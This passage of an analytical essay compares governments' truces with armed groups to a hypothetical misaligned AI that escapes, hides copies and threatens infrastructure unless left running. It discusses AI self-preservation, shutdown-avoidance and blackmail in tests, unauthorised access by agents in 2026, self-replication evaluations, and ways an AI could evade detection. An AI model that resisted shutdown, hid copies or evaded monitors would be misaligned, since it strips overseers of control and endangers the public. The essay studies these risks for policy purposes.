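Putin called the mutiny treason in a televised speech. By that evening, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had arranged a deal. Prigozhin would move to Belarus, Russia would drop the charges, and his men could join the army, go home or follow him. Five days later, Putin received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin.

Wagner then gave up much of what had made it dangerous. The defence ministry said in July that it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, including tanks, and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition. On 23 August Prigozhin's jet crashed between Moscow and St Petersburg, killing all ten people on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin.

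American officials' early assessment was that an explosion on board, probably deliberate, had brought the aircraft down. The Kremlin called suggestions that it had ordered the killing an absolute lie. Putin later said investigators had found fragments of hand grenades in the bodies. Russia declined to open an inquiry under international aviation rules, so there is no independent account of the cause.

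If the Kremlin did kill Prigozhin, it may have intended to from the day of the mutiny. William Burns, the CIA director, said publicly in July that he expected Putin to take revenge in his own time. A delay would have let the ministry collect the weapons and learn who ran the African operations. But Prigozhin moved freely around Russia and Africa that summer, and the Kremlin may have decided to kill him only later, when it concluded that he was rebuilding his power. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, the state took over most of the African business and many of the fighters rather than destroying the organisation along with its leaders.

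### How often truces end in renewed war

Three dramatic cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, Joakim Kreutz's 2015 briefing for the German development institute IDOS, counts 357 endings of civil conflicts between 1946 and 2012, using data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP).

| How the fighting ended | Number | Followed by ten years of peace |
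|---|---|---|
| Victory for one side | 124 | 61% |
| Peace agreement | 42 | 48% |
| Ceasefire | 45 | 47% |
| No clear outcome | 146 | 31% |

In UCDP's coding, a ceasefire does not settle the dispute. Many of the tacit arrangements that resemble accommodation fall in the last row, because it includes conflicts in which both sides stayed mobilised but deaths fell below 25 a year. More than two-thirds of these conflicts resumed within a decade.

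But a government can resume a war without destroying the group. Kreutz found only nine outright victories, by either side, in conflicts that had lasted five years or more. This count may leave out some victories that followed a truce, because UCDP treats fighting that stops and restarts as separate episodes. A government that destroys a group soon after a truce can therefore appear to have won a short war.

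Conflict can recur without the original group. *Global Termination and Recurrence Macro Trends* (Quinn and Hauenstein, 2023) found that new groups caused about 59 percent of recurrences after peace accords and 71 percent after government victories. The data can therefore count a country as a case of failed peace even if the state kept its agreement with the original group.

The Civil Conflict Ceasefire dataset covers about 2,200 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020. The Economist's *What Israel and Hamas can learn from past ceasefires* (2025) reports that about half succeeded or outlasted the study, a third failed, and fighting resumed within a year after four-fifths of the ceasefires without monitors. Ruohomäki's *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (2025) reports that about 76 percent had no monitoring, so fighting must have resumed within a year after roughly 60 percent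 of all ceasefires. These figures are compatible only if many of the "successes" were short truces, such as a three-day pause to collect the dead, that lasted as long as planned before fighting resumed.

Madhav Joshi and Jason Quinn, who count differently, found that only 20 percent of ceasefires hold from the start, according to WGBH's *Why broken ceasefires are actually good for peace* (2016). They also found that the best predictor of a ceasefire's success was the number of failed agreements before it.

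These rates don't show what a government intended when it signed. ETH Zurich's *Why conflict parties cease fighting* reports that nearly 70 percent of the agreements gave a peaceful resolution as a main purpose, but a side that wanted time to rearm would say the same. Events just after a truce failed are more informative. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Illusion of Ceasefires* cites Patrick Burke's study of 25 wars, in which an offensive followed 84 percent of 105 failed ceasefires, on average within 13 days. An army can rarely organise an offensive from nothing in 13 days, so many of these sides must have prepared during the truce. But careful commanders also prepare for fighting during a truce they hope will last, and either side may have launched the attack.

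### Groups that states have left alone

Myanmar has tolerated the Wa army since 1989, and India has kept its ceasefire with the main Naga faction since 1997. Both states grew stronger for much of that time but did not attempt a final offensive. Ruohomäki argues that Myanmar's ceasefires lasted as long as the army and local elites both profited from the ceasefire zones. If a government's share of such profits is large enough, destroying the armed group would cost it money even if it won easily.

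Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, kept a ceasefire from 1991 to 2020. Morocco became far stronger in that time and held most of the territory behind a fortified sand wall. Polisario declared the truce over in November 2020, after a Moroccan operation at a border crossing, but the fighting since has been limited. Morocco already had most of what it wanted, and it could not destroy Polisario without risking war with Algeria, where the group has its main camps.

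A state that breaks a truce may still fail to destroy the group. Myanmar's army had a ceasefire with the Kachin Independence Army from 1994 until June 2011. The army attacked after the group, like the Wa, refused to become border guards. The Kachin survived and have taken more territory since the 2021 coup. In the Philippines, President Joseph Estrada launched an all-out war on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in 2000, despite a ceasefire signed three years earlier, and captured its main camp. The group survived, and in 2014 it signed a peace agreement that led to a Muslim autonomous region.

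Destruction seems to require a large shift in power and a group that the state finds very hard to tolerate. Both conditions held for the Tigers and the Chechen commanders, and for El Salvador's gangs after their killings of March 2022. Morocco had the advantage in power, but Polisario was doing it little harm.

### Protection that makes enemies

A group can protect itself by keeping its weapons. Prigozhin's fighters gave up their tanks in July, and he died the next month. But weapons that could deter an offensive can usually support one as well. During the ceasefire, the Tigers built up a small air force and a fleet of suicide boats, which made them more dangerous to attack but also made them look as if they were preparing for war.

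Hostage-taking works in a similar way. It can force a government to negotiate, as the kidnappers in Chechnya found, but every kidnapping makes more people want the kidnappers destroyed. It also fails against a government that will accept the hostages' deaths. Prabhakaran seems to have hoped that the civilians trapped with him would bring foreign pressure for a ceasefire. Several governments called for one, but the army kept advancing.

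A foreign patron can protect a group for longer, as Algeria has protected Polisario for half a century. But a patron can also make the state keener to be rid of the group, as happened with Tajikistan's Uzbek-linked commanders. The group also depends on other people's decisions, as Hezbollah did when it lost its supply route after Assad fell in Syria.

The group could instead ask the state to limit its own strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) notes that rising states sometimes prevent wars by accepting demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes, and asks why they do not do this more often. A government that faces only one armed group might agree to keep its army out of a border strip. It is much less likely to cap the size of the whole army, which it needs against other enemies, and it was the army's growth that led to the Tigers' destruction.

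Written limits seem to help. *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive* (Wise, 2026) describes research in which violence stayed suspended for longer when ceasefires included commitments to reduce the capacity for violence, such as demobilisation, demilitarised zones and outside guarantees. Parties that already trust each other may be more willing to sign such terms, which would explain part of the difference. To protect the group, the guarantors also have to arrive before it demobilises.

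## How far does an AI that demands to be left running resemble an armed group?

Weapons, hostages and foreign patrons can protect an armed group, but a state that grows strong enough may overcome all of them. An AI could have another protection, because copies of it can run in many places at once. Suppose a misaligned AI's opponents cannot find or switch off all the computers it runs on. It can damage power grids, payment networks and other systems people depend on, and it offers not to do so if governments leave it alone. Governments have accepted much the same offer from armed groups.

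Outside controlled research, no AI is known to have demanded to be left running, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports no confirmed attempts to avoid shutdown. In tests, researchers at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have seen AI agents try to avoid shutdown, sometimes by deceiving or pressuring people. The closest case to such a demand is a safety test that Anthropic reported in May 2025. Gordon Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, describes how a model that had learned it would be shut down tried to blackmail its creator over an extramarital affair. This was coercion, but the setting was artificial and the developer had control of the model throughout.

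Saying that an AI "wants" something here means that its choices consistently favour some outcome, as a chess program's choices favour checkmate. It does not mean that the AI has feelings.

### Aims and supporters

An AI that asks only to be left running would be fighting a war of constraint, as cartels do, and governments find that easier to live with than a war of conquest. But they would need to know that the AI wanted nothing more, and doubt about its aims makes toleration harder. Staniland could study what political movements wanted before they came to power. For an AI, much of the evidence would come from tests before it escaped. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a search of more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. The search found none, but in a few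 cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The developers of a misaligned AI may also have misjudged it once already.

Hezbollah has voters and runs hospitals, and attacking it risks a conflict with the people who rely on it. Some people already rely on AI too. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 percent had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. When one companion service went down, hourly posts in its users' online forum rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects society's growing dependence on AI, along with lobbying by AI companies, to make governments more reluctant to restrict it.

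But these people depend on a commercial service, which the company could keep running while the government hunted for a rogue copy. An AI without human supporters would be politically easier to attack. It would also have less reason to behave well, because it could not lose public support as the Pakistani Taliban did when they advanced into Buner. An AI that already runs something essential, such as a hospital's computer systems, would be harder to attack because removing it could harm patients.

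Policymakers would probably also feel more of the harm from an AI than they do from gangs in poor districts, because a failed power grid or banking system would affect them too. They would therefore be less likely to underestimate the harm of tolerating it.

### Territory and patrons

The nearest equivalent of territory for an AI is computing power and network access. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in a fairly small number of large data centres. If an AI needed one of these data centres to survive, inspectors could monitor the site much as the United Nations monitored FARC's camps in 2017. Because nobody lives in a data centre, ceding one would also be less harmful than ceding El Caguán.

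But a hidden AI might need far less. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs, but the finished model can run on only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Normal training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem.

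Because an AI can be copied, a government could inspect an agreed data centre every day and still not know whether the AI was also running somewhere else. In Staniland's terms, control would be fragmented, as in the Naga hills, without a clear boundary like the Wa area's. This makes toleration harder, unless someone finds a way to verify that there are no hidden copies.

A foreign government might shelter an AI in return for its services. Barnett worries about states that acquire many AI chips and refuse to let others track the chips, and such a state would be an obvious refuge. Other governments might then have to tolerate the AI to avoid a war with its patron, as Morocco has tolerated Polisario partly because of Algeria. They could also press the patron to restrain the AI. But Algeria has little reason to fear that Polisario will turn on it, whereas a misaligned AI could endanger the state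 that sheltered it. A patron would therefore make toleration more likely, but the toleration might not last as long.

### Restraint and command

A government would soon notice an attack that seriously damaged a power grid, but it might not know who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A hostile state or a criminal could exploit this uncertainty by attacking a target and letting the AI take the blame, as cartels do with their rivals.

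It would be harder still to see whether the AI was growing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, warns that a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer traces and pace its activity to avoid detection. El Salvador's gangs hid bodies when the government rewarded them for a lower murder count. An AI that governments rewarded for causing no damage could likewise hide new copies. Governments would find it harder to tolerate such an AI because, while it was quiet, they couldn't tell whether it was keeping its promise or preparing to break it.

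An AI might control its copies better than most armed groups control their members. Maskhadov could not stop Chechen commanders from kidnapping people or invading Dagestan. Copies of one model start with identical weights, so if one would accept a truce, the others probably would in the same circumstances. *Signals in the Noise* also cites tests in which models moved other models' weights to another server to prevent their deletion, a sign that AI systems might protect each other without a leader's orders.

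If copies behave alike, toleration becomes easier, and if one broke the agreement, that would be strong evidence of how the rest would behave. But copies can diverge if they receive different instructions or further training, and an outsider could alter one. A government might not be able to tell whether the copy it was negotiating with spoke for the others. It also could not arrest the hardliners and leave a more moderate faction in charge, as happened with the Sicilian Mafia.

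*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues more broadly against treating an AI like a human adversary. Deterrence requires an opponent that weighs threats and changes its behaviour to avoid them. Sanctions, lawsuits and even force may have little effect on an AI that can replicate and secure its own computing power. But an AI that asked to be left running would have shown that it has something to lose. Threatening that loss would be difficult in practice, because governments would need to be able to take away some of the AI's computing power, and in this scenario they cannot find all of it.

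### An AI that wants only to persist

Whether an AI has a reason to keep running depends on its goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a comparison between two courses of action:

*V*(continue) > *V*(stop)

*V* is how well each course of action serves the AI's goal, counting all its consequences. The inequality may fail if, for example, the AI has finished its task or another system can take over. Even if it holds, the AI may have neither the means nor a learned tendency to resist shutdown. An AI whose goal was its own continued operation would nearly always favour continuing.

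Such an AI might resemble Provenzano's Mafia, which survived by avoiding attention. It might not need many resources to survive. For example, if each hidden copy had a 10 percent chance of surviving a worldwide search, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 88 percent with 20 copies and 98.5 percent with 40. The second 20 copies would add only about 10 percentage points. If making them made a search much more likely, the AI would do better to stop at 20.

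The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an opposing argument in 2008, proposing that capable, goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their final goal. An AI that cared only about survival could still make itself safer by weakening the people who might delete it. The example above also assumes that copies survive independently, but a method that finds one copy may find them all. In that case, extra copies add less protection, and the AI has more to gain from preventing the search. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats Omohundro's argument as a reason to investigate self-protective behaviour, but cautions that it does not show that any particular trained system has a stable motive to preserve itself.

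An AI that runs continuously needs electricity and replacement hardware. As long as people supply these, an AI that wants only to persist has a strong reason not to damage the grid or drive its suppliers into a war. This dependence would make its restraint more believable than a promise alone would.

### An AI that needs ever more

An AI whose goal requires more and more resources would be much harder to tolerate. *Signals in the Noise* points out that an AI's capability, unlike a human adversary's, scales with its computing power. Each concession of computing power would therefore make the AI better able to demand or take more. A conflict that started as a war of constraint might end in something close to conquest, even if each demand was small.

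The calculation in the first section assumed that the yearly harm from toleration stayed the same. If the harm grows by a fraction *g* each year, the total becomes

*t*/(1 − *d*(1 + *g*))

as long as *d*(1 + *g*) is below 1. In the original example, *t* was 2, *d* was 0.9 and fighting had an expected cost of 52.

| Yearly growth in harm | Total cost of toleration | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Tolerate |
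| 5% | 36 | Tolerate |
| 8% | 71 | Fight |
| 12% | No limit | Fight |

Fighting becomes the better choice once the harm grows by more than about 7 percent a year. The example probably understates the case for acting early, because it keeps the chance of winning fixed, and a growing AI would become harder to defeat.

A government might not know at first whether an AI wanted only to persist or needed to grow, since both kinds could ask for the same thing. To find out, it could propose a strict limit on computing power. An AI that wanted only to persist could accept the limit, while one that needed to grow would have a reason to refuse. Acceptance would be weaker evidence than refusal, because an AI with hidden copies could agree and grow elsewhere.

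### Could an AI be beyond defeat?

The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills an AI would need to spread without human help. Its RepliBench evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

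RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures each skill needed for replication separately. The tasks are simplified and often use simulated versions of outside services. According to the institute, a model that fails some of them probably cannot replicate on its own, but passing them all would not prove that it could. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place. The institute thought they were unlikely to replicate in real conditions and had seen no evidence of models trying to do so unprompted.

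The separate scores can mislead. An AI with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But if it could make ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 75 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the people looking for the AI.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that these demonstrations fell far short of a robust ability to survive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could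 start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

METR had unusual access to internal models, but the companies could redact information or leave the exercise without public notice. All these assessments also predate the models released later in 2026, so they may understate what the newest ones can do.

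The main argument that an escaped AI could survive is that it could hide easily. A few GPUs and a one-terabyte file are much easier to hide than an army. Some participants in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But their scenario began with an AI that had already spread widely, so it provides little evidence about how likely an AI is to reach that point.

An escaped AI, however, would have to keep finding money and machines while people searched for it. It might also fall behind its opponents' AI systems, because a few GPUs can run a leading model but cannot train its successor by current methods. How long its opponents would stay ahead depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a training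 run that once took 10,000 GPUs would take about 1,100 at the low estimate and about three at the high one. An escaped AI that could use the more efficient methods might then train a better version of itself on hidden machines.

Governments could also use extreme measures. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to act against the rogue AI. Barnett warns that even a pulse or an internet shutdown might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. Either could also do as much damage as the AI was threatening, so a government might be unwilling to use them even if it could.

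### How institutions responded in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that agents acted against real outside targets in 10 of 122 test runs.

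The institutions concentrated on containment. OpenAI said that the company that had run the tests for Anthropic, and similar ones for OpenAI, had added safeguards to its testing environment. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reported that the UK AI Security Institute declared an incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of that incident. In October, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents.

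None of this shows how governments would treat a coercive AI, because none of the agents made a demand. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes agents pursuing the tasks their testers had set, by means the testers had not authorised. No agent threatened harm if people shut it down, or offered restraint in return for being left running. The testers could also stop the runs easily, so what the first section calls a campaign would have taken little effort and very likely succeeded. Even a government willing to bargain with a stronger AI would have chosen containment here.

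The incidents are more informative about detection. The UK institute's tests began on 25 July, so some of the activity may have continued for days before anyone noticed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

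## Could a bargain that leaves such an AI running last?

If governments could not contain such an AI, they would have to decide whether to accept its offer, and much would depend on how fast it was growing. If the yearly harm in the running example rises by 10 percent a year, the total harm from tolerating the AI is 200 instead of 20. The total for a campaign with a 30 percent chance of success is 52, so growth seems to make fighting the better choice.

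But the figure of 52 holds only if an AI that survives the campaign does the same harm every year afterwards. An AI that was growing before the campaign would probably keep growing. If the harm after a failed campaign also rises by 10 percent a year, the figure for fighting becomes 10 + 0.7 × 6/0.01, or 430, and toleration is the better choice again.

| | Cost of toleration | Cost of fighting | Fighting pays if the chance of success exceeds |
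|---|---|---|---|
| The harm never grows | 20 | 52 | 0.83 |
| The harm grows only under toleration | 200 | 52 | 0 |
| The harm grows either way | 200 | 430 | 0.68 |

Growth still strengthens the case for fighting, because it lowers the chance of success needed from about 0.83 to 0.68. That threshold can't fall much further. As the harm mounts up, the cost of the campaign itself stops mattering, and the threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from a tolerated AI and the harm from one that has survived an attack. With harms of 2 and 6, fighting is never worthwhile if the chance of success is below two in three.

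These illustrative numbers assume that the harm always grows at the same rate, and that the cost of a campaign and its chance of success stay fixed. Suppose instead that the chance of success is 75 percent this year and 65 percent next year. Fighting now costs 160, which is less than toleration, but by next year toleration is the better choice. A government that waits a year may therefore have to tolerate the AI indefinitely, which gives the AI a reason to draw out negotiations.

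### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

Goldstein asks whether people and AI systems could make peace. He assumes that the AI has goals that conflict with humanity's, can anticipate what others will do, and is roughly as powerful as people are. The last assumption matters because a much weaker AI would pose little danger, and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain.

AI systems have no government to make war or peace for them, but Goldstein doesn't think they need one. They could pool money in digital currencies and make decisions by online vote, or fight as a loose guerrilla movement. Goldstein's analysis also covers a single AI acting alone.

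The next premise, from Fearon, is that some deal should leave both sides better off than a war. Goldstein then gives three reasons why people and AI systems might fail to find or keep such a deal.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. In an invented example, they dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, and many ways of dividing the 100 would leave both better off than war. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56, and no division of the 100 can give both that much. Such disagreement is likely because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems may also analyse the same evidence differently from people. Leaders who regard AI as a tool may not believe it could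 win at all, and so may see no reason to negotiate.

The balance of power may also shift as AI systems improve, sometimes abruptly. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational parties can often reach bargains despite gradual shifts, so sudden ones are more dangerous. In some disputes, the deal itself shifts the balance. For example, letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little more powerful, and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. Agreeing to an AI's demand to be left running also shifts the balance, because it strengthens the AI in every later negotiation.

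Goldstein expects the AI to be the side that gains power. If an escaped AI instead fell behind its opponents' newer systems, it would have the stronger reason to attack early.

Third, a limited conflict may not stay limited. Human enemies often restrain themselves at lines both can recognise, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians for a government to spare, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. The Naga ceasefire could match the rebels' camps with the army's posts, but it is hard to say what a government would leave alone in return for an AI leaving hospitals alone. Goldstein revives an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a "price list" that sets out in advance what the attacker will lose for each attack. Such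 a list might match each city with a particular cluster of computers.

He also suggests testing AI systems' abilities better, giving the systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and limiting how fast their abilities grow. Of these, a limit on growth would do the most to make toleration bearable in the calculation above, but it is also the hardest to enforce against an AI with hidden copies.

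### Trade instead of a truce

Under a truce, each side only has to leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this isn't enough, and that peace has to make both sides richer. In their model, humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are arbitrary numbers, but their order matters.

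| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

The obvious remedy is a legal right not to be shut down, which is close to what the AI in this scenario demands. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people could still make an AI with this right work for them. The right has to leave the AI with more than the 1,000 it would get from mutual conflict, and people with more than the 3,000 they would get by letting the AI go its own way, or they will not keep to the arrangement. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000 to divide, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people meets both conditions. If the attack yields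 only 3,999, no split does, although the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The right is also hard to believe in, because upholding it would be a continual burden on people, and they could repeal it.

A contract not to fight would be no better, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might sell an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and the prospect of many more gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. In the table, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000. Suppose peace also brings each side trade worth 300 a year, and each year's trade is valued at 0.9 times the previous year's. The trade is then worth 3,000 in total, so the attack no longer pays.

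Trade of this kind would make peace possible but would not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side would also need some reason to expect peace from the other.

Critics worry that an AI would use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that where these rights affect an AI's behaviour at all, they expect the effect to be good, because the AI would have more to lose from a war. They add that, because of comparative advantage, people could remain useful trading partners even to an AI that was better than them at everything. Suppose an AI could do in one hour a repair that takes a technician ten. If the AI could earn $1,000 in that hour doing other work, and the technician charges $20 an hour, hiring the technician saves the AI $800. But if the AI could run another copy of itself for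 a few dollars an hour, it would have no reason to hire anyone. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people, so their proposal can keep the peace only until an AI becomes that powerful.

A court can enforce a judgement only if it can find the losing party or its property. Giving an AI rights helps to some extent. Salib and Goldstein point out that a fine threatens an AI with a bank account, but not one that already expects to be shut down. An AI with hidden copies could still keep enough money and computing power out of the court's reach to survive a judgement against it.

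Trade is easier to verify than a truce. A buyer can test whether a medicine works, but nobody can easily test whether an AI has stopped copying itself. An AI could deliver everything it had sold while preparing for war. Among armed groups, trade has both sustained truces and funded wars. Myanmar's ceasefires lasted where the army and local elites both made money from them, while in Sudan gold paid for the force that went to war with the army.

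Salib and Goldstein want the law to offer these rights to AI systems generally, as part of a settled legal order. If a government instead granted them only after an AI had threatened the power grid, other AI systems could learn that threats work. In India's Northeast, the prospect of a deal encouraged new armed groups to form.

### Deals with an AI that can still be shut down

AI safety researchers have also proposed making deals much earlier, with misaligned AIs that are still under their developers' control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about an AI that hides its misalignment and sabotages safety work, but has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Its developer will probably also replace it soon with a more capable model, which may not share its goals.

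The developer would offer to pay this AI for help, such as demonstrating that it is misaligned, stopping its sabotage, or reporting security holes it has found. The developer would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, so the AI would not have to rely on the developer alone. The foundation would invest most of the money and hold it until people had better tools for reading an AI's motives. They could then check the records to see whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

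Such an AI might accept a small offer even if it doubted the developer's promise. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of getting everything it wants by rebelling, and the developer offers a deal worth 5 percent of everything it wants. If it thinks the developer is only half likely to keep its promise, the deal is still better, because it can expect 2.5 percent from the deal and 1 percent from rebellion. Now suppose that another AI has escaped and has a 70 percent chance of getting everything it wants by fighting. If it also thinks the promise is only half likely to hold, even an offer of everything would be worth 50 percent to it, so governments would have to earn its trust before any offer could succeed. These comparisons assume that an AI values outcomes in proportion to their size. An AI that had modest wants or disliked risk might settle for less.

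The early deal can also leave people in a stronger position, because the developer gets information and work that make later AI systems safer, and can retrain the AI if it refuses. A government that later gives way to an AI holding the power grid only avoids the threatened harm, and people may end up weaker because the AI keeps the means to make the threat again.

Even the early deal has commitment problems on both sides. Developers routinely put AI systems in fictional situations to see how they behave, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The AI may also forget the negotiation, while the developer keeps everything the AI revealed. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a proposal for AI companies to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and to compensate AI systems they have deceived in tests. The article also describes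 how a reward for confessing could backfire, since an AI paid for each proven piece of past scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. It is also unclear whether a deal made in one conversation would bind every other copy of the model.

Researchers have tried offering a deal to a real model at least once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks it would otherwise have deceived them about. In some versions they also offered money for causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take the objection to Fish. The trial suggests that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but it is little evidence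 of what an AI with real power would accept.

### When one state tolerates what another attacks

The bargain discussed so far has two parties, but an AI that could run anywhere would have to deal with many governments, and none of them could promise that the others would leave it alone. Lebanon had the same difficulty with Hezbollah, since Israel could still bomb whatever the Lebanese cabinet agreed to tolerate.

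In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how such attacks might come about. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's most advanced AI project because the rival could keep control of the AI and come to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They conclude that states will sabotage projects that threaten them, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter anyone from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

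The sabotage could start with spying and secret interference in an AI's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground takes three to five times as long.

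A state that agreed to leave a misaligned AI running would give its rivals the second of these reasons to attack. They might think the first applied too if they suspected the state was getting something from the AI in return. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections so that states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Inspections could show that the state was not secretly developing the AI, but the AI would still be out of control.

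Their form of deterrence works best before an AI escapes, because it threatens a government or company that can decide to stop, and a project whose buildings can be attacked. Once an AI has hidden copies in several countries, a strike on one data centre may provoke the AI without destroying it.

Even a small risk from each state adds up. Suppose ten states could launch a serious attack on the AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The bargain then has about an 82 percent chance of surviving one year and a 13 percent chance of surviving ten. Real decisions would not be independent, since states watch each other and one attack might set off more. Even so, the bargain can be no more likely to last than the most aggressive state is to refrain from attacking.

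But each state would also rather leave an attack on the AI to someone else, because every state would benefit from the AI's destruction while the attacker might suffer most of the retaliation. Each Mexican cartel would likewise rather have left the lobbying to its rivals. The AI could encourage states to hold back by retaliating only against whoever attacked it. If it threatened everyone instead, the states that tolerated it would have a reason to restrain the others, but they would also have a shared enemy. In either case, a lasting bargain would need most of the capable states to agree on what counted as a breach and who could respond to it.

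### Tolerating the AI to gain time

A government might accept the bargain only until it no longer needed to. Meanwhile, it could disconnect hospitals and power stations from the networks the AI can reach, replace software the AI has compromised, and look for a way to find the hidden copies.

Securing critical infrastructure against such an AI would take years. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators can leave known security holes open for years or even decades, because some systems have to run without interruption and others depend on old software whose maker has gone out of business. If an attack burned out the large transformers in a power grid, replacing them could take years.

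In the running example, suppose five years of preparation would raise the chance of destroying the AI from 30 to 90 percent, and the harm grows by 10 percent a year throughout. The expected loss is about 73 if the government tolerates the AI for five years and then attacks, 200 if it tolerates the AI permanently, and 430 if it attacks immediately. The government therefore has a strong incentive to agree to a truce while preparing to break it.

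The AI can make the same calculation. It has a 70 percent chance of surviving an attack now and a 10 percent chance of surviving one in five years. As in Powell's account of shifting power, it may do better to fight at once. The government could try to hide its preparations, but an AI inside the power companies' systems might see the orders for new equipment. The government could not reassure the AI by limiting itself to defensive work either. If better defences halved the harm the AI could do after a failed attack, the chance of success above which the government would do better to attack would fall from 0.83 to 0.67, even with no growth.

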